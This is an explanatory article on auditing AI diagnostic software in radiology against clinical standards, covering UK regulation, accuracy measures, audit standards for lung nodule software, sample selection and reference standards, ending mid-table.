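# Auditing AI Diagnostic Software in Radiology Against Clinical Standards

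## What a clinical audit of diagnostic AI is

A clinical audit is a structured check of practice or output against a standard agreed in advance, repeated after any change. Radiology departments have long audited their own work, such as how well staff position patients for X-rays and whether reports answer the referring doctor's question. Many departments now use artificial intelligence (AI) software that detects disease on medical images, and they can audit its output by the same method. They review past scans, establish as well as they can what each one showed, and count how often the software was right. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), 69% of UK radiology departments were using AI tools at the time of the college's 2024 census.

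### What the software does

Radiologists have used computer programs to help them look for disease for about 30 years. Older programs searched for features that engineers had defined by hand, such as the shape or texture of a lump. Current software learns its own features from large collections of example images.

Hospitals use this software in different ways when reading scans. In triage, it analyses each scan on arrival and moves suspicious ones up the reporting list, so that a radiologist opens a scan with a probable brain haemorrhage before a routine follow-up. In concurrent reading, the radiologist sees the software's marks, often a box or a coloured overlay, while looking at the scan. In second-reader use, the radiologist reads the scan unaided and only then checks the software's marks for anything missed. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*,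 a joint statement by five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) note that the mode of use may affect how one analyses performance. An audit has to account for the mode because the same error does different harm in each. If a triage tool misses a haemorrhage, a radiologist still reads the scan, but perhaps hours late. In concurrent reading, a false mark may only waste time, or it may lead a tired radiologist to report something that is not there.

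The software usually bases its marks on a score it computes for each scan, say from 0 to 100. A score at or above a set threshold counts as positive and anything lower as negative, and the radiologist may see only this yes or no. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also causes more false alarms.

A threshold that suits one set of images may not suit another. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening site that upgraded the software of its mammography system. The upgrade changed the contrast and processing of the images, and the AI tool's recall rate (the share of women's studies it flagged for further tests) tripled to nearly half of all studies. The rate returned to what clinicians expected after the team set a new threshold. An audit result therefore applies to one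 version of the AI, at one threshold, on one set of scanners, and the audit team should record all three.

### The audit cycle

The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance on radiation law, *IR(ME)R* (2026), adopts a definition of clinical audit as "systematic review of care against explicit criteria and the implementation of change". By this definition, a team that finds performance falling short of the criteria has not completed an audit until it makes changes.

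*Esperanto*, the European Society of Radiology (ESR) guide to clinical audit, dates modern clinical audit to the late 1990s, when it became part of clinical governance, the framework that makes healthcare organisations accountable for the quality of their care. In its 1989 white paper *Working for Patients*, the British government had already asked National Health Service (NHS) doctors to take part in what it called medical audit. Clinical audit entered European radiation law in a 1997 directive and remained in the 2013 directive that replaced it.

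The cycle starts with an audit standard, the level of performance the team expects of the software or service. The team also sets a target, the share of cases that must meet the standard to pass the audit. It then collects data, compares the result with the target, makes a change if the result falls short, and measures again. For fracture software, the standard might be that the software marks a fracture whenever one is present, and the target might be 95% of fracture cases.

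An audit that didn't involve AI gives a simple example of the whole cycle. In *Adequacy of Lateral Ankle Radiograph Views in Acute Trauma Setting*, Imtiaz, Rahim and colleagues (2025) checked whether side-on ankle X-rays at a British trauma unit met four criteria drawn from national guidelines and positioning references. The orthopaedic and radiology departments set a target of 100% for each criterion. After the first 100 X-rays were checked, the unit held a teaching session and put up posters, and the next 100 were then checked. The number that met the criterion rose from 83 to 95 for the position of the fibula, from 61 to 85 for proper superimposition of the two domes of the ankle bone, and from 69 to 92 for a clear joint space. It stayed at 99 for including all the required anatomy. All four results were still below the target.

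The change step differs for AI because teaching sessions can't correct the software. A hospital can ask the manufacturer to recalibrate or retrain the product, adjust the threshold if the product allows it, restrict the kinds of scan the software analyses, train staff to recognise its usual mistakes, or stop using it. The hospital then re-audits to check whether the change worked.

### Evaluation, monitoring and research

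The Royal College of Radiologists' March 2026 guidance distinguishes auditing AI software from evaluating and monitoring it. Evaluation is an assessment before or at the point of deployment to confirm that the software performs as expected. Auditing is a structured, periodic review of outputs against reference standards. Monitoring is the continuous or routine observation of performance and safety indicators to detect change.

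In a clinical audit of diagnostic software, a team takes a sample of scans and establishes what they showed, to find out which of the software's flags were correct. The college's protocol for software that detects pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) is an example. An audit differs from evaluation, such as running a product on 500 old scans before signing a contract, and from monitoring, such as counting each week how many scans the software flags and how many it fails to process. Weekly counts take little effort and can reveal a sudden change, as with the tripled recall rate in breast screening, but they do not show which flags were correct.

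The college's wording leaves a gap, however. A reference standard is the best available finding of what a scan really showed, and it allows a team to mark each output right or wrong. It does not settle how many wrong outputs are too many. That takes an audit standard, fixed beforehand. Without one, the project is what the Health Research Authority (2017), the body that oversees health research in England, calls a service evaluation: work designed "solely to define or judge current care". A project that reports the software's accuracy and stops there belongs in this category, whatever its title. (The college's "evaluation" before deployment is a different thing, despite the shared word.)

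The Health Research Authority defines research as an attempt to derive "generalisable or transferable" new knowledge. Research in the NHS normally needs review by a research ethics committee, and it may involve allocating patients to different forms of care. Clinical audit and service evaluation do not involve such allocation. BSUH, an NHS trust, explains in *How to determine if your project is research, audit or service evaluation* that they need neither ethics committee review nor the authority's approval, although the team should register the project. For doubtful cases, the authority offers an online questionnaire, *Is my study research?*, where it notes that post-market surveillance does not usually count as research. The ankle X-ray team used the authority's decision tool, concluded that its audit needed no ethical approval, and registered the audit with the hospital's clinical governance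 team.

An audit follows a lighter procedure than research but supports a narrower claim. An audit of 400 chest X-rays at one hospital describes how the software performed on that hospital's patients and scanners. A team that sets out to show that the product works in hospitals generally is doing research and should seek the necessary approvals. Patient confidentiality applies in either case.

### Counting right and wrong answers

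Once a team knows what each scan showed, it can sort the scans into a two-by-two table. The numbers here are invented and describe 1,000 scans, 100 of which show the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Software negative | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The college recommends calculating four measures from such a table. Two of them start from the truth and read down the columns:

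- Sensitivity is the share of scans with the disease that the software calls positive: 90 ÷ 100 = 90%.
- Specificity is the share of scans without the disease that it calls negative: 855 ÷ 900 = 95%.

The other two start from the software's answer and read along the rows:

- Positive predictive value is the share of positive calls that are correct: 90 ÷ 135 = 67%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of negative calls that are correct: 855 ÷ 865 = 98.8%.

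A radiologist looking at a flagged scan wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged scans that show disease. Here one flag in three is false, even though the software is right on 95% of healthy scans, because healthy scans outnumber diseased ones by nine to one and a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. The share of false flags rises as the disease becomes rarer. If sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% and 95%, the results for 1,000 scans are as follows.

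| Scans with the disease | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (40%) | 360 | 30 | 92% | 93.4% |
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 45 | 67% | 98.8% |
| 20 (2%) | 18 | 49 | 27% | 99.8% |

The general formula, with prevalence meaning the share of scans that show the disease, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

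A hospital that installs software tested on a sample in which disease was common should therefore expect a much lower positive predictive value on its ordinary workload, even if the product has no fault. Sensitivity and specificity may also shift, because disease tends to be more obvious in patients at a specialist clinic than in patients in general practice.

The 2% row also shows why overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor measure for an audit. Software that never flagged anything would be right on 98% of those scans and would miss every patient with the disease.

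### Confidence intervals and p-values

An audit examines a sample, and another sample from the same hospital would give a slightly different result. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as the range of true values reasonably compatible with the audited sample. The intervals here are at the 95% level, which means that if a team drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

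In the invented example, the software found 90 of 100 diseased scans. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94% (by Wilson's method, a common formula for proportions). If it had found 18 of 20, the sensitivity would still be 90%, but the interval would run from about 70% to 97%. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of diseased scans, not the total number of scans. At a prevalence of 2%, an audit of 1,000 scans contains only 20 with the disease, too few to distinguish a very good product from one that misses more than a quarter of cases. The interval accounts only for chance in sampling. If the team chose its scans badly or mislabeled which ones showed disease, the real error may be much larger.

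A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really no difference. In the ankle audit, the share of X-rays with properly superimposed domes rose from 61% to 85%, and Imtiaz and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0002. If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur in about 2 of every 10,000 such comparisons. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

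The p-value is not the probability that the finding is wrong, and it does not measure whether a difference is large enough to matter to patients. It also does not show that a department has met its target, since 85% is still well short of 100%. A high p-value does not prove that the two rounds had equal pass rates. For the fourth ankle criterion, 99 of 100 X-rays passed in both rounds and the p-value was 1.0, but 99 out of 100 is compatible with any true rate from about 95% to nearly 100%, so the audit could have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

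### Who must do what

In Great Britain, the law divides the work between the hospital and the manufacturer. The hospital's duties come mainly from the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 (IR(ME)R), which cover X-rays, computed tomography (CT), mammography and nuclear medicine. These duties fall on the "employer", the organisation responsible for the safety of the service. *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) extended them to AI from 1 October 2024 by widening the definition of equipment to include software that "directly assists an operator in carrying out a clinical evaluation", which means interpreting the result of an exposure.

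The employer must keep an inventory of this software that records the company name, the brand name, the current version, the year of original installation and the year that version entered clinical use. Employers already had to provide for clinical audit, and the same amendment requires them to provide for appropriate action on the results as well. Where a hospital sends scans to an outside reporting company, the two employers must co-operate and share the information each needs to comply.

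The Royal College of Radiologists noted in August 2026 that Northern Ireland had not yet adopted the amendments. Software that only processes an image before anyone interprets it need not be listed in the inventory. The inventory requirement also does not cover AI for magnetic resonance imaging or ultrasound, because these scans use no ionising radiation, though the college suggests listing it anyway. Government guidance rules out autonomous use of the software, and a trained person remains responsible for interpreting each exposure.

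Manufacturers must monitor their products after sale, which is known as post-market surveillance. Strengthened rules became law on 16 December 2024 and took effect on 16 June 2025, as the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) confirms in *First major overhaul of medical device regulation comes into force* (2025). Regulation 1 of *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2024) set this six-month gap. The rules apply to devices that manufacturers place on the market or put into service from 16 June 2025, so a hospital should not assume that they cover a product it installed earlier. The college's March 2026 guidance gives their start date as 1 October 2024, which is the start date of the radiation amendment.

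The regulations as made require a manufacturer to maintain a surveillance system and a written plan for each device, and to analyse its performance data throughout its lifetime. Incidents include an erroneous result from a diagnostic device that informs a treatment decision, so a missed fracture can qualify. If the incident led or might have led to death or serious harm, the manufacturer must report it within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health.

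The manufacturer's surveillance does not replace the hospital's own monitoring. IR(ME)R requires employers to test equipment, now including interpretive software, and to set criteria for acceptable performance, but professional guidance provides the practical detail. The Royal College of Radiologists advises each department to name a person responsible for monitoring, audit outputs regularly, track how often the AI and the radiologists disagree, and report adverse incidents to the MHRA independently of the vendor. This work is considerable and grows with every product because each new tool currently needs its own monitoring arrangement, which is partly why the college called for a single national monitoring system in January 2026.

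In the European Union, Article 58(e) of the 2013 radiation safety directive requires clinical audits "in accordance with national procedures", so member states decide how audits work in practice. They had until 6 February 2018 to put the directive into national law. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, and federal rules require mammography facilities to audit their outcomes every year. For AI more broadly, two American radiology societies joined the statement by Brady and colleagues, which is not legally binding. It recommends evaluating a product's accuracy on the intended patients before introducing it, then monitoring it for drift, a change in performance over time.

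## Choosing the standard and making it measurable

Under IR(ME)R, each employer has to decide what level of performance it will accept from its software. An audit team can take that level from a clinical guideline or screening programme, the manufacturer's claims, the service's performance before it used AI, or the team's own judgement of what patients need. The wording of the standard matters as much as its source, because two teams can apply the same figure to the same scans and reach opposite results if they count differently.

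### Where a standard can come from

A national guideline or screening programme is usually the best source for the standard. The body responsible for it does not sell the software, and every site uses the same figure, so hospitals can compare results. England's lung cancer screening programme, for example, limits the false positives of software that detects lung nodules, small spots that are mostly harmless but may be early cancers.

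Few such figures exist, however. Burzić, O'Dowd and Baldwin (2026) report in *How to Translate Quality Standards Into Good Lung Cancer Screening Programmes* that the English programme has developed standards for measuring effectiveness, but that NHS England has not yet published them. Outside screening, there may be none. In *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived computer-aided detection (CAD) software*, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, found too little evidence to recommend nodule software for people having a chest CT scan because of symptoms that suggest lung cancer. It restricted 11 products to research in that group.

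A limit written for one kind of scan may also be unsuitable for another. The screening programme uses slices no thicker than 1.25 mm. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* describes a comparison on 102 routine CT examinations with 5 mm slices. Two commercial systems produced 5.28 to 7.97 false positives per scan, and radiologists produced 1.61 to 3.56. At least one of those radiologists would have exceeded the screening programme's limit of fewer than two.

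A manufacturer's claim is specific to the product, and checking it shows whether the hospital received what it paid for. The college's *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) advises NHS organisations to implement AI only after someone has confirmed the claimed accuracy. AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch team reports success with CAD software for lung nodules* describes such a check by Martins Jarnalo and colleagues at a Dutch teaching hospital. On 145 chest CT scans, the software, Veye Chest, had a sensitivity of 88% with 1.04 false positives per scan, compared with 87% and 1.06 in its specification.

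Matching the manufacturer's claim of 87% shows that the product performed as advertised, but not that 87% is good enough for patients. Manufacturers also choose the scans and settings behind their claims, and these choices may make the product look better than it is.

A team that wants to know whether AI has improved care can use the service's own past performance as the standard, because it comes from the same hospital's patients and scanners. The Royal College of Radiologists advises recording how the pathway performs before deployment, including how accurate the reporters are without AI. The team has to collect these data before the software goes live, and the standard will be low if the service was already performing poorly.

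The record also depends on who read the scans. In *Deep learning for the detection of benign and malignant pulmonary nodules* (Hendrix, Hendrix and colleagues, 2023), five thoracic radiologists read the same 100 scans from one hospital, and their sensitivity for benign nodules that needed follow-up ranged from 66% to 94%.

A radiologist's performance can be the wrong standard for standalone AI, meaning the software's output on its own. *Validation of a deep learning computer aided system* (Murchison, Ritchie and colleagues, 2022), co-written by the manufacturer's staff, tested a version of the same Veye product under an earlier name. Radiologists working without the software averaged 0.11 false positives per scan, while the software averaged 0.62 at the same sensitivity. A team that required the software to match 0.11 would reject a product that might still help as a second reader, since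 a radiologist can dismiss a false mark in moments.

A locally set level can reflect how the hospital uses the software and how many follow-up scans it can provide. The college recommends that teams discuss an acceptable level in advance and define exactly what they will measure. A hospital could choose a figure it already knows it can reach, so the team should record the level, the reasons for it and the date before anyone sees the results.

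NHS England's *NHS Population Screening Standards* (2025) describes a shadow standard, which is useful when nobody knows enough to choose a sensible threshold. The screening programme defines the measure, collects data for a stated period, and then either sets a threshold or withdraws the standard. A hospital that does the same is carrying out a service evaluation, not an audit, until it sets a threshold.

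### The college's template for lung nodule software

In October 2021, the Royal College of Radiologists published an audit template for nodule software in CT screening, *An audit to assess the quality of artificial intelligence (AI)/computer aided detection*. Computer-aided detection (CAD) is the older name for software that marks suspicious areas. An experienced radiologist reviews the software's marks on a suggested 50 examinations, and the team compares the results with two standards, one from the screening programme and one from the manufacturer.

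| Audit standard | Target |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 2 false positives per case is "desirable" | 100% of scans |
| Sensitivity and false positives are within the range the manufacturer claims | 100% of scans |

For the limit on false positives, the template cites the NHS protocol for what was then the Targeted Lung Health Checks programme. Version 2 of NHS England's *Standard protocol prepared for the Targeted Lung Health Checks Programme*, dated November 2022, contains almost the same sentence. The template is a year older, so its wording presumably comes from the first version, which dates from 2019.

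NHS England has since made the limit a requirement without changing the number. Version 3 of the *Standard protocol prepared for the Lung Cancer Screening Programme*, dated February 2025, describes fewer than two per case as "required". NHS England's web page for the current documents, *Standard protocol and quality assurance standards for the Lung Cancer Screening Programme*, lists version 3. A team that copies the template today would therefore treat a national requirement as optional.

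The template also cites a companion document on quality assurance, but the figure does not come from that document's software standard. NHS England's *Quality assurance standards prepared for the Targeted Lung Health Checks programme* (2022) and *Quality assurance standards prepared for the Lung Cancer Screening Programme* (2025) both make CAD a minimum requirement for radiology software, but the measures attached to that requirement cover only slice thickness and image reconstruction.

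In both versions of the protocol, the sentence about false positives comes without supporting evidence, a definition of a false positive or a minimum sensitivity. Without a minimum sensitivity, software that marked nothing would meet the limit. Software can also find most nodules but produce many false positives. *External validation of the performance of commercially available deep-learning-based lung nodule detection* reports a test of one product on screening scans from 43 Japanese patients with lung cancer. The product found 96 of 100 nodules but also produced 300 false positives, about seven per scan. The template is right to pair the limit with a standard for sensitivity.

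### Where the template's arithmetic fails

Researchers usually report false positives as an average over all scans, and a "rate" of fewer than two per case most naturally means that average. The template applies the limit to each scan separately, which is much harder to meet. The Dutch hospital's average of 1.04 is below two, but if those false positives fell at random across scans, about 28% of scans would have two or more. In an audit of 50 scans, about 14 would breach the limit, and the software would fail.

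Even a far better product would probably fail a 100% target, because a single scan that breaches the limit fails the audit. If the true breach rate were only 2%, the chance that 50 randomly chosen scans all comply would be 0.98 to the power 50, or 36%. It would be 82% with 10 scans and 13% with 100. Auditing more scans tells a team more about the software but makes the software less likely to pass, so a 100% target gives teams an incentive to audit fewer scans.

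An average can hide a few scans with many false positives. If 45 scans had no false positives and five had 19 each, the average would be 1.9. A team concerned about this could add a separate, realistic limit, such as no more than four false positives on at least 95% of scans.

More basically, the second standard uses sensitivity, which is measured across a set of scans. A target is the share of cases that meet the standard, so each case must be able to meet or miss it. On a scan with one nodule, sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%, and neither is "within range" of a claimed 87%. On a scan with no nodules, sensitivity is undefined because the calculation would divide by zero. This was true of 97 of the 145 scans in the Dutch sample, so two-thirds of the sample could never have counted towards the target.

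The word "range" is also a problem. The Dutch hospital's product came with single figures, 87% and 1.06, so a team would have to invent a range around them. Taken literally, the standard would also fail software that performed better than claimed. Setting a minimum for sensitivity and a maximum for false positives would avoid both problems.

The template wrongly defines sensitivity as d ÷ c, where c is the number of nodules the radiologist confirmed. Item d records whether the software correctly identified a nodule as solid or sub-solid (partly or wholly hazy on CT). The formula should be e ÷ c, because item e is the number of confirmed nodules the software detected. For example, if the software detected 36 of 40 confirmed nodules and classified 34 of those 36 correctly, its sensitivity would be 36 ÷ 40 = 90%, but the template's formula would give 34 ÷ 40 = 85%.

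The template also includes the percentage of scans "correctly characterised" as solid or sub-solid, but sets no standard for it. One scan may contain both types, so the team should measure the percentage of nodules instead and report each type separately. In Murchison and colleagues' test, the software classified 94.2% of nodules correctly overall, but only 68.4% of the sub-solid ones. The overall figure mostly reflected the solid nodules, which outnumbered the sub-solid ones by 325 to 57. The lower accuracy on sub-solid nodules matters because they are more likely to be cancer.

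### Counting patients, scans or nodules

Auditors can mark the software right or wrong for each patient, each scan or each nodule. Suppose a scan shows a nodule in the right lung, and the software misses it but marks a blood vessel in the left lung as a nodule. The software is correct if the auditors score by scan, because it called an abnormal scan positive, but it has made two errors if they score by nodule, a miss and a false positive.

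Counting by scan suits some questions, such as how many people the software would send for further review. In *Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program*, expert readers called 147 of 779 scans positive. The software called 272 positive, including 136 of those 147, so half of its positive scans were ones the experts had called negative. These figures describe the extra workload well, but a team could not use them to test a limit of two false positives per scan, because they do not include the number of marks.

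Counting by nodule shows whether the software marked the right place, but it makes specificity meaningless, because nobody can count the true negatives, which are all the places in a lung with no nodule and no mark. *Automated detection of lung nodules and coronary artery calcium using artificial intelligence* nevertheless gives a specificity of 70.8% by patient and 37.8% by nodule for the same software and 117 patients. The lower figure appears to combine a count of patients with a count of marks. The patient results imply that the software correctly called 34 patients free of nodules, and it made 56 false-positive marks in all. Dividing 34 by 34 + 56 gives 37.8%. The average number of false positives per scan, here 0.48, is the better measure.

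Nodule counts also give more weight to patients with many nodules. In the external test by Hendrix and colleagues, 25 of the 100 patients had metastases (cancers that had spread to the lung), which made up 113 of the 303 nodules. Software that did well on those patients would look good overall, even if it often missed the nodule in patients who had only one. A team can guard against this by also reporting the share of patients with nodules in whom the software found at least one.

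The team also needs a rule for matching marks to nodules. Hendrix and colleagues counted a nodule as found if the centre of the mark lay within the nodule's radius, and Murchison and colleagues used a similar rule. The team needs another rule for second marks on the same nodule. Five of the 50 false positives that Hendrix and colleagues inspected were duplicates of this kind.

### The smallest nodule that counts

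Software usually finds large nodules more easily than small ones, so a higher minimum size tends to raise its sensitivity. Hendrix and colleagues measured the effect at an external hospital by changing the minimum diameter and the number of false positives they allowed.

| Minimum diameter | Nodules | Sensitivity at 0.125 false positives per scan | At 1 per scan | At 2 per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
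| 3 mm | 303 | 68.6% | 92.4% | 94.4% |
| 4 mm | 262 | 76.3% | 94.3% | 96.2% |
| 5 mm | 215 | 79.1% | 94.4% | 96.7% |

Raising the minimum nodule size from 3 mm to 5 mm increased sensitivity by two percentage points at one false positive per scan and by more than ten at the strictest setting. A hospital that compares its result for nodules of 3 mm and above with a manufacturer's claim for 5 mm and above could wrongly conclude that the product is underperforming.

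The screening protocol sets the minimum at 5 mm or 80 mm³, but these are not the same size. A spherical nodule 5 mm across has a volume of about 65 mm³, and one of 80 mm³ is about 5.3 mm across, so a 5.2 mm nodule would count by diameter but not by volume. The protocol recommends volume for solid nodules, and diameter for sub-solid ones or where the software cannot outline a nodule reliably. It also lowers the minimum to 4 mm or 30 mm³ for new nodules on later scans, so the team should not apply one limit to all scans.

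It matters who measures the nodules, because if the software's own measurements decided which ones counted, its errors would change the standard it had to meet. In the Dutch check, the software and the radiologists disagreed about the size of 23 nodules, and the radiologists measured 19 of them as smaller than the software did.

The template uses a 5 mm minimum nodule size in one of its indicators but leaves it out of the list of data to collect. It also has no rule for a mark on a real 4 mm nodule. Counting that mark as a false positive would penalise the software for finding a real nodule. Hendrix et al. and Murchison et al. counted marks on nodules below their minimum sizes as neither true nor false positives. Inflammatory nodules raise a similar question because, under the protocol, radiologists are expected to dismiss obvious ones even when the software flags them.

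### The score threshold

Nodule software applies its threshold to each possible nodule, not to the whole scan. Murchison and colleagues tested their product at a threshold of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, where it found about 95% of the nodules that needed follow-up, with about seven false positives per scan. They considered one to two false positives per scan more acceptable, and at that rate sensitivity fell to between 82.3% and 89.0%. The same product could therefore pass or fail the NHS limit depending on its threshold. A team should also check that a manufacturer's claimed sensitivity and false-positive rate come from the same threshold, because the manufacturer could quote the best figure for each.

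Hendrix and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.647 at one hospital and 0.573 at the other to average one false positive per scan. If a hospital adjusts the threshold using its own scans, it should audit the software on different ones. Otherwise the software will meet the limit because the team tuned it to do so on those scans.

The template includes the product's name and version but not the threshold. If the supplier will not disclose the number, the team can record the name of the setting and get written confirmation that it stayed the same throughout the audit period.

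### A standard that can be passed or failed

NHS England's 2025 guidance requires every screening standard to define its numerator and denominator, which would have prevented most of the template's problems. The version below defines both for first screening scans. It takes the false-positive limit from the NHS protocol and, as an example, the minimum sensitivity from the Dutch hospital's product specification. A team would replace that sensitivity with the figure claimed for its own product, after checking that the claim uses the same definitions.

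| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Software | The named product and version, at the threshold in clinical use, unchanged throughout the audit period |
| Scans | First screening CT scans with slices of 1.25 mm or less, one per patient |
| Nodules that count | Solid nodules of at least 80 mm³, or at least 5 mm across if volume is unreliable; sub-solid nodules at least 5 mm across. Radiologists check the measurements. Obvious inflammatory nodules do not count |
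| Nodule found | The centre of at least one mark lies inside the nodule |
| False positive | The centre of the mark lies outside any real nodule. Duplicate marks, and marks on real nodules that do not count, go into a separate total |
| Standard 1 | False positives ÷ all scans is below 2.0 |
| Standard 2 | Nodules found ÷ all nodules that count is at least 87% |
| Result | The software passes only if it meets both standards |

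Neither standard needs a further target of 100% of scans, because each already produces one result for the whole sample. The separate total records duplicates and very small nodules because they still take up a radiologist's time. A team can instead count duplicates as false positives, provided it decides to do so before the audit begins.

Suppose an audit uses 50 scans containing 40 nodules that count. The software finds 34 of them and produces 60 false positives. Its average of 1.2 false positives per scan meets the first standard, but its sensitivity of 85% misses the second, so it fails. Finding one more nodule would have raised its sensitivity to 87.5%, enough to pass. With so few nodules, the confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, and the team should report it beside the result.

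## Selecting the scans and establishing what they showed

Once the standard is in writing, the audit team needs scans to test the software on and a reliable finding of what each scan showed. Mistakes here can distort the result more than a badly worded target. In 2025, researchers at a London hospital trust reported a sensitivity of 96% for software that detects lung clots, but they had checked every scan the software marked positive and only about 2% of those it marked negative. Their own counts imply a sensitivity between about 17% and 74%.

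### Consecutive, random and enriched samples

A consecutive sample contains every eligible scan from a set period, so it has the hospital's real mix of patients and nobody can leave out the awkward cases. Maiter, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, used such a sample at Sheffield Teaching Hospitals to test Samsung software that marks possible cancers on chest X-rays. They included all 5,722 adult chest X-rays requested by general practitioners and taken on three of the hospital's machines over eight months.

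The drawback is that most diseases are rare in ordinary work. Only 92 of the Sheffield patients (1.6%) had lung cancer. At that rate, a team would need more than 6,000 X-rays to include 100 cancers. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* (Gobira, Moreira do Amaral and colleagues, 2025) used all eligible chest X-rays from three months at a São Paulo hospital. One of the 1,470 patients had a pneumothorax. The software found it, which gives a sensitivity of 100% with a confidence interval from 2.5% to 100%. The paper nevertheless concludes that the software was notably accurate for pneumothorax.

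For a random sample, a computer draws scans from the full list of eligible scans. The sample has the same mix of patients as the list, apart from chance, and the team can cover a whole year and every scanner without reading every scan. But rare diseases are still scarce. A random sample of 200 of the Sheffield X-rays would have contained about three cancers.

An enriched sample deliberately includes extra diseased scans. It gives a precise sensitivity with much less work, but its positive predictive value (the share of positive calls that are correct) does not apply to ordinary patients. Earlier tests of the Samsung software used 800 X-rays, 75% of which showed cancer. Sensitivity ranged from 51.1% to 79.1% across the four hospital datasets, and Sheffield's result of 60.9% fell within that range. But only 5.6% of the software's positive calls in Sheffield were correct. With the same sensitivity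 and specificity, about 92% would be correct in a sample where 75% of patients had cancer.

If the team finds the extra diseased scans by searching old reports for the disease, it will get only the cases that radiologists noticed, which are probably the easier ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this kind of problem spectrum bias in its 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests, and warns that leaving out difficult cases makes a product look better than it is.

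Requiring a firm diagnosis can skew the sample in another way. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* included only patients who had a chest CT during the same visit as their X-ray. The CT made the diagnosis more certain, but doctors do not order CT for everyone who has a chest X-ray, so these patients were probably sicker or harder to diagnose than most.

### Scans the software rejects

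Software does not give an answer for every scan. It may reject a scan for showing the wrong body part, for example, or fail for no apparent reason. If the team drops these scans, its result covers only the scans the software could process.

Suppose a hospital sends the software 100 scans of patients with a disease, and the software rejects seven and detects the disease on 90 of the other 93. Its sensitivity is 97% for the scans it processed but 90% for the scans it received. The team should report both figures, but the second matters more to patients because a triage tool cannot move a rejected scan up the reporting list.

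Rejection rates vary between studies. The Sheffield software processed all 5,722 X-rays. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the London lung clot software rejected 61 scans, 27 because they showed the wrong body part and 34 for unknown reasons. Those 34 would probably have contained only one or two clots, so they made little difference. But the paper cites an earlier study in which the same product rejected 7.3% of scans, enough to change a result. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, a study at a Madrid hospital, excluded 67 of 851 eligible patients because the image was poor or the AI gave no reading, though a hospital using that software would still have to care for those patients.

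The FDA recommends a complete account of how many cases the team planned to test, tested, analysed and left out. Some products also give unclear answers, such as the Madrid software's "doubtful" label. The FDA suggests calculating the results twice, counting unclear answers first as positive and then as negative. Another option is to give these answers their own row in the results table, as *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* does for inconclusive breast samples.

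### Ranking the reference standards

The next step is to establish what each scan showed. The possible reference standards are listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Reference standard | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pathology or outcome | A biopsy, or a cancer diagnosis in the following months | Many patients never have a biopsy, and disease may appear after the scan |
| Follow-up imaging | A chest CT after an X-ray | Patients who have it differ from those who do not |
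| Expert panel | Two radiologists re-read each scan and a third settles disagreements | A panel cannot see disease that does not show on the scan |
| Original report | The radiologist's report from routine work | It includes that radiologist's mistakes |
| Labels extracted from reports by software | A program searches reports for the word "pneumothorax" and its variants | It adds labelling mistakes to the radiologist's |

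This order is only a guide. Doctors do not biopsy a suspected lung clot, so an expert panel may be the best standard available.

A team should also use the same standard for positive and negative scans where it can. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of sources of bias, describes a well-known study of a nuclear medicine test for lung clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results, 57 had angiography, the best test for clots at the time. The investigators counted the other 74 as free of clots because no clots came to light later. Checking negative scans with a weaker test may leave some missed cases undetected, which makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

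When the original report is the benchmark, the comparison measures how often the software agrees with the radiologist who wrote it. Both can be wrong when they agree, and when they disagree, the comparison cannot show which was right. The FDA therefore recommends the term positive percent agreement instead of sensitivity, although the calculation is the same.

Extracting labels with software saves work in a large audit, but labelling errors can distort the results. Gobira and colleagues used a program based on language models to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and two radiologists checked a random subset by hand. The paper gives no error rate for the labels, and even a low rate matters when a disease is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports describe a disease, and the labelling program finds all 20 but wrongly adds 1% of the other 980. About 30 scans would then be labelled as diseased.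 Diagnostic software that made no mistakes would flag only the 20 that really are, so its sensitivity would appear to be 67%.

### One product, two reference standards

Maiter and colleagues compared the Sheffield software with two reference standards: the radiologist's report and a lung cancer diagnosis by the hospital's multidisciplinary team, which considers scans, tissue samples and the patient's history. They also compared the radiologists' reports with the team's diagnoses.

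| What they tested | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Suspicious nodule in the report | 54.5% | 83.2% | 5.5% |
| Software | Cancer diagnosis | 60.9% | 83.3% | 5.6% |
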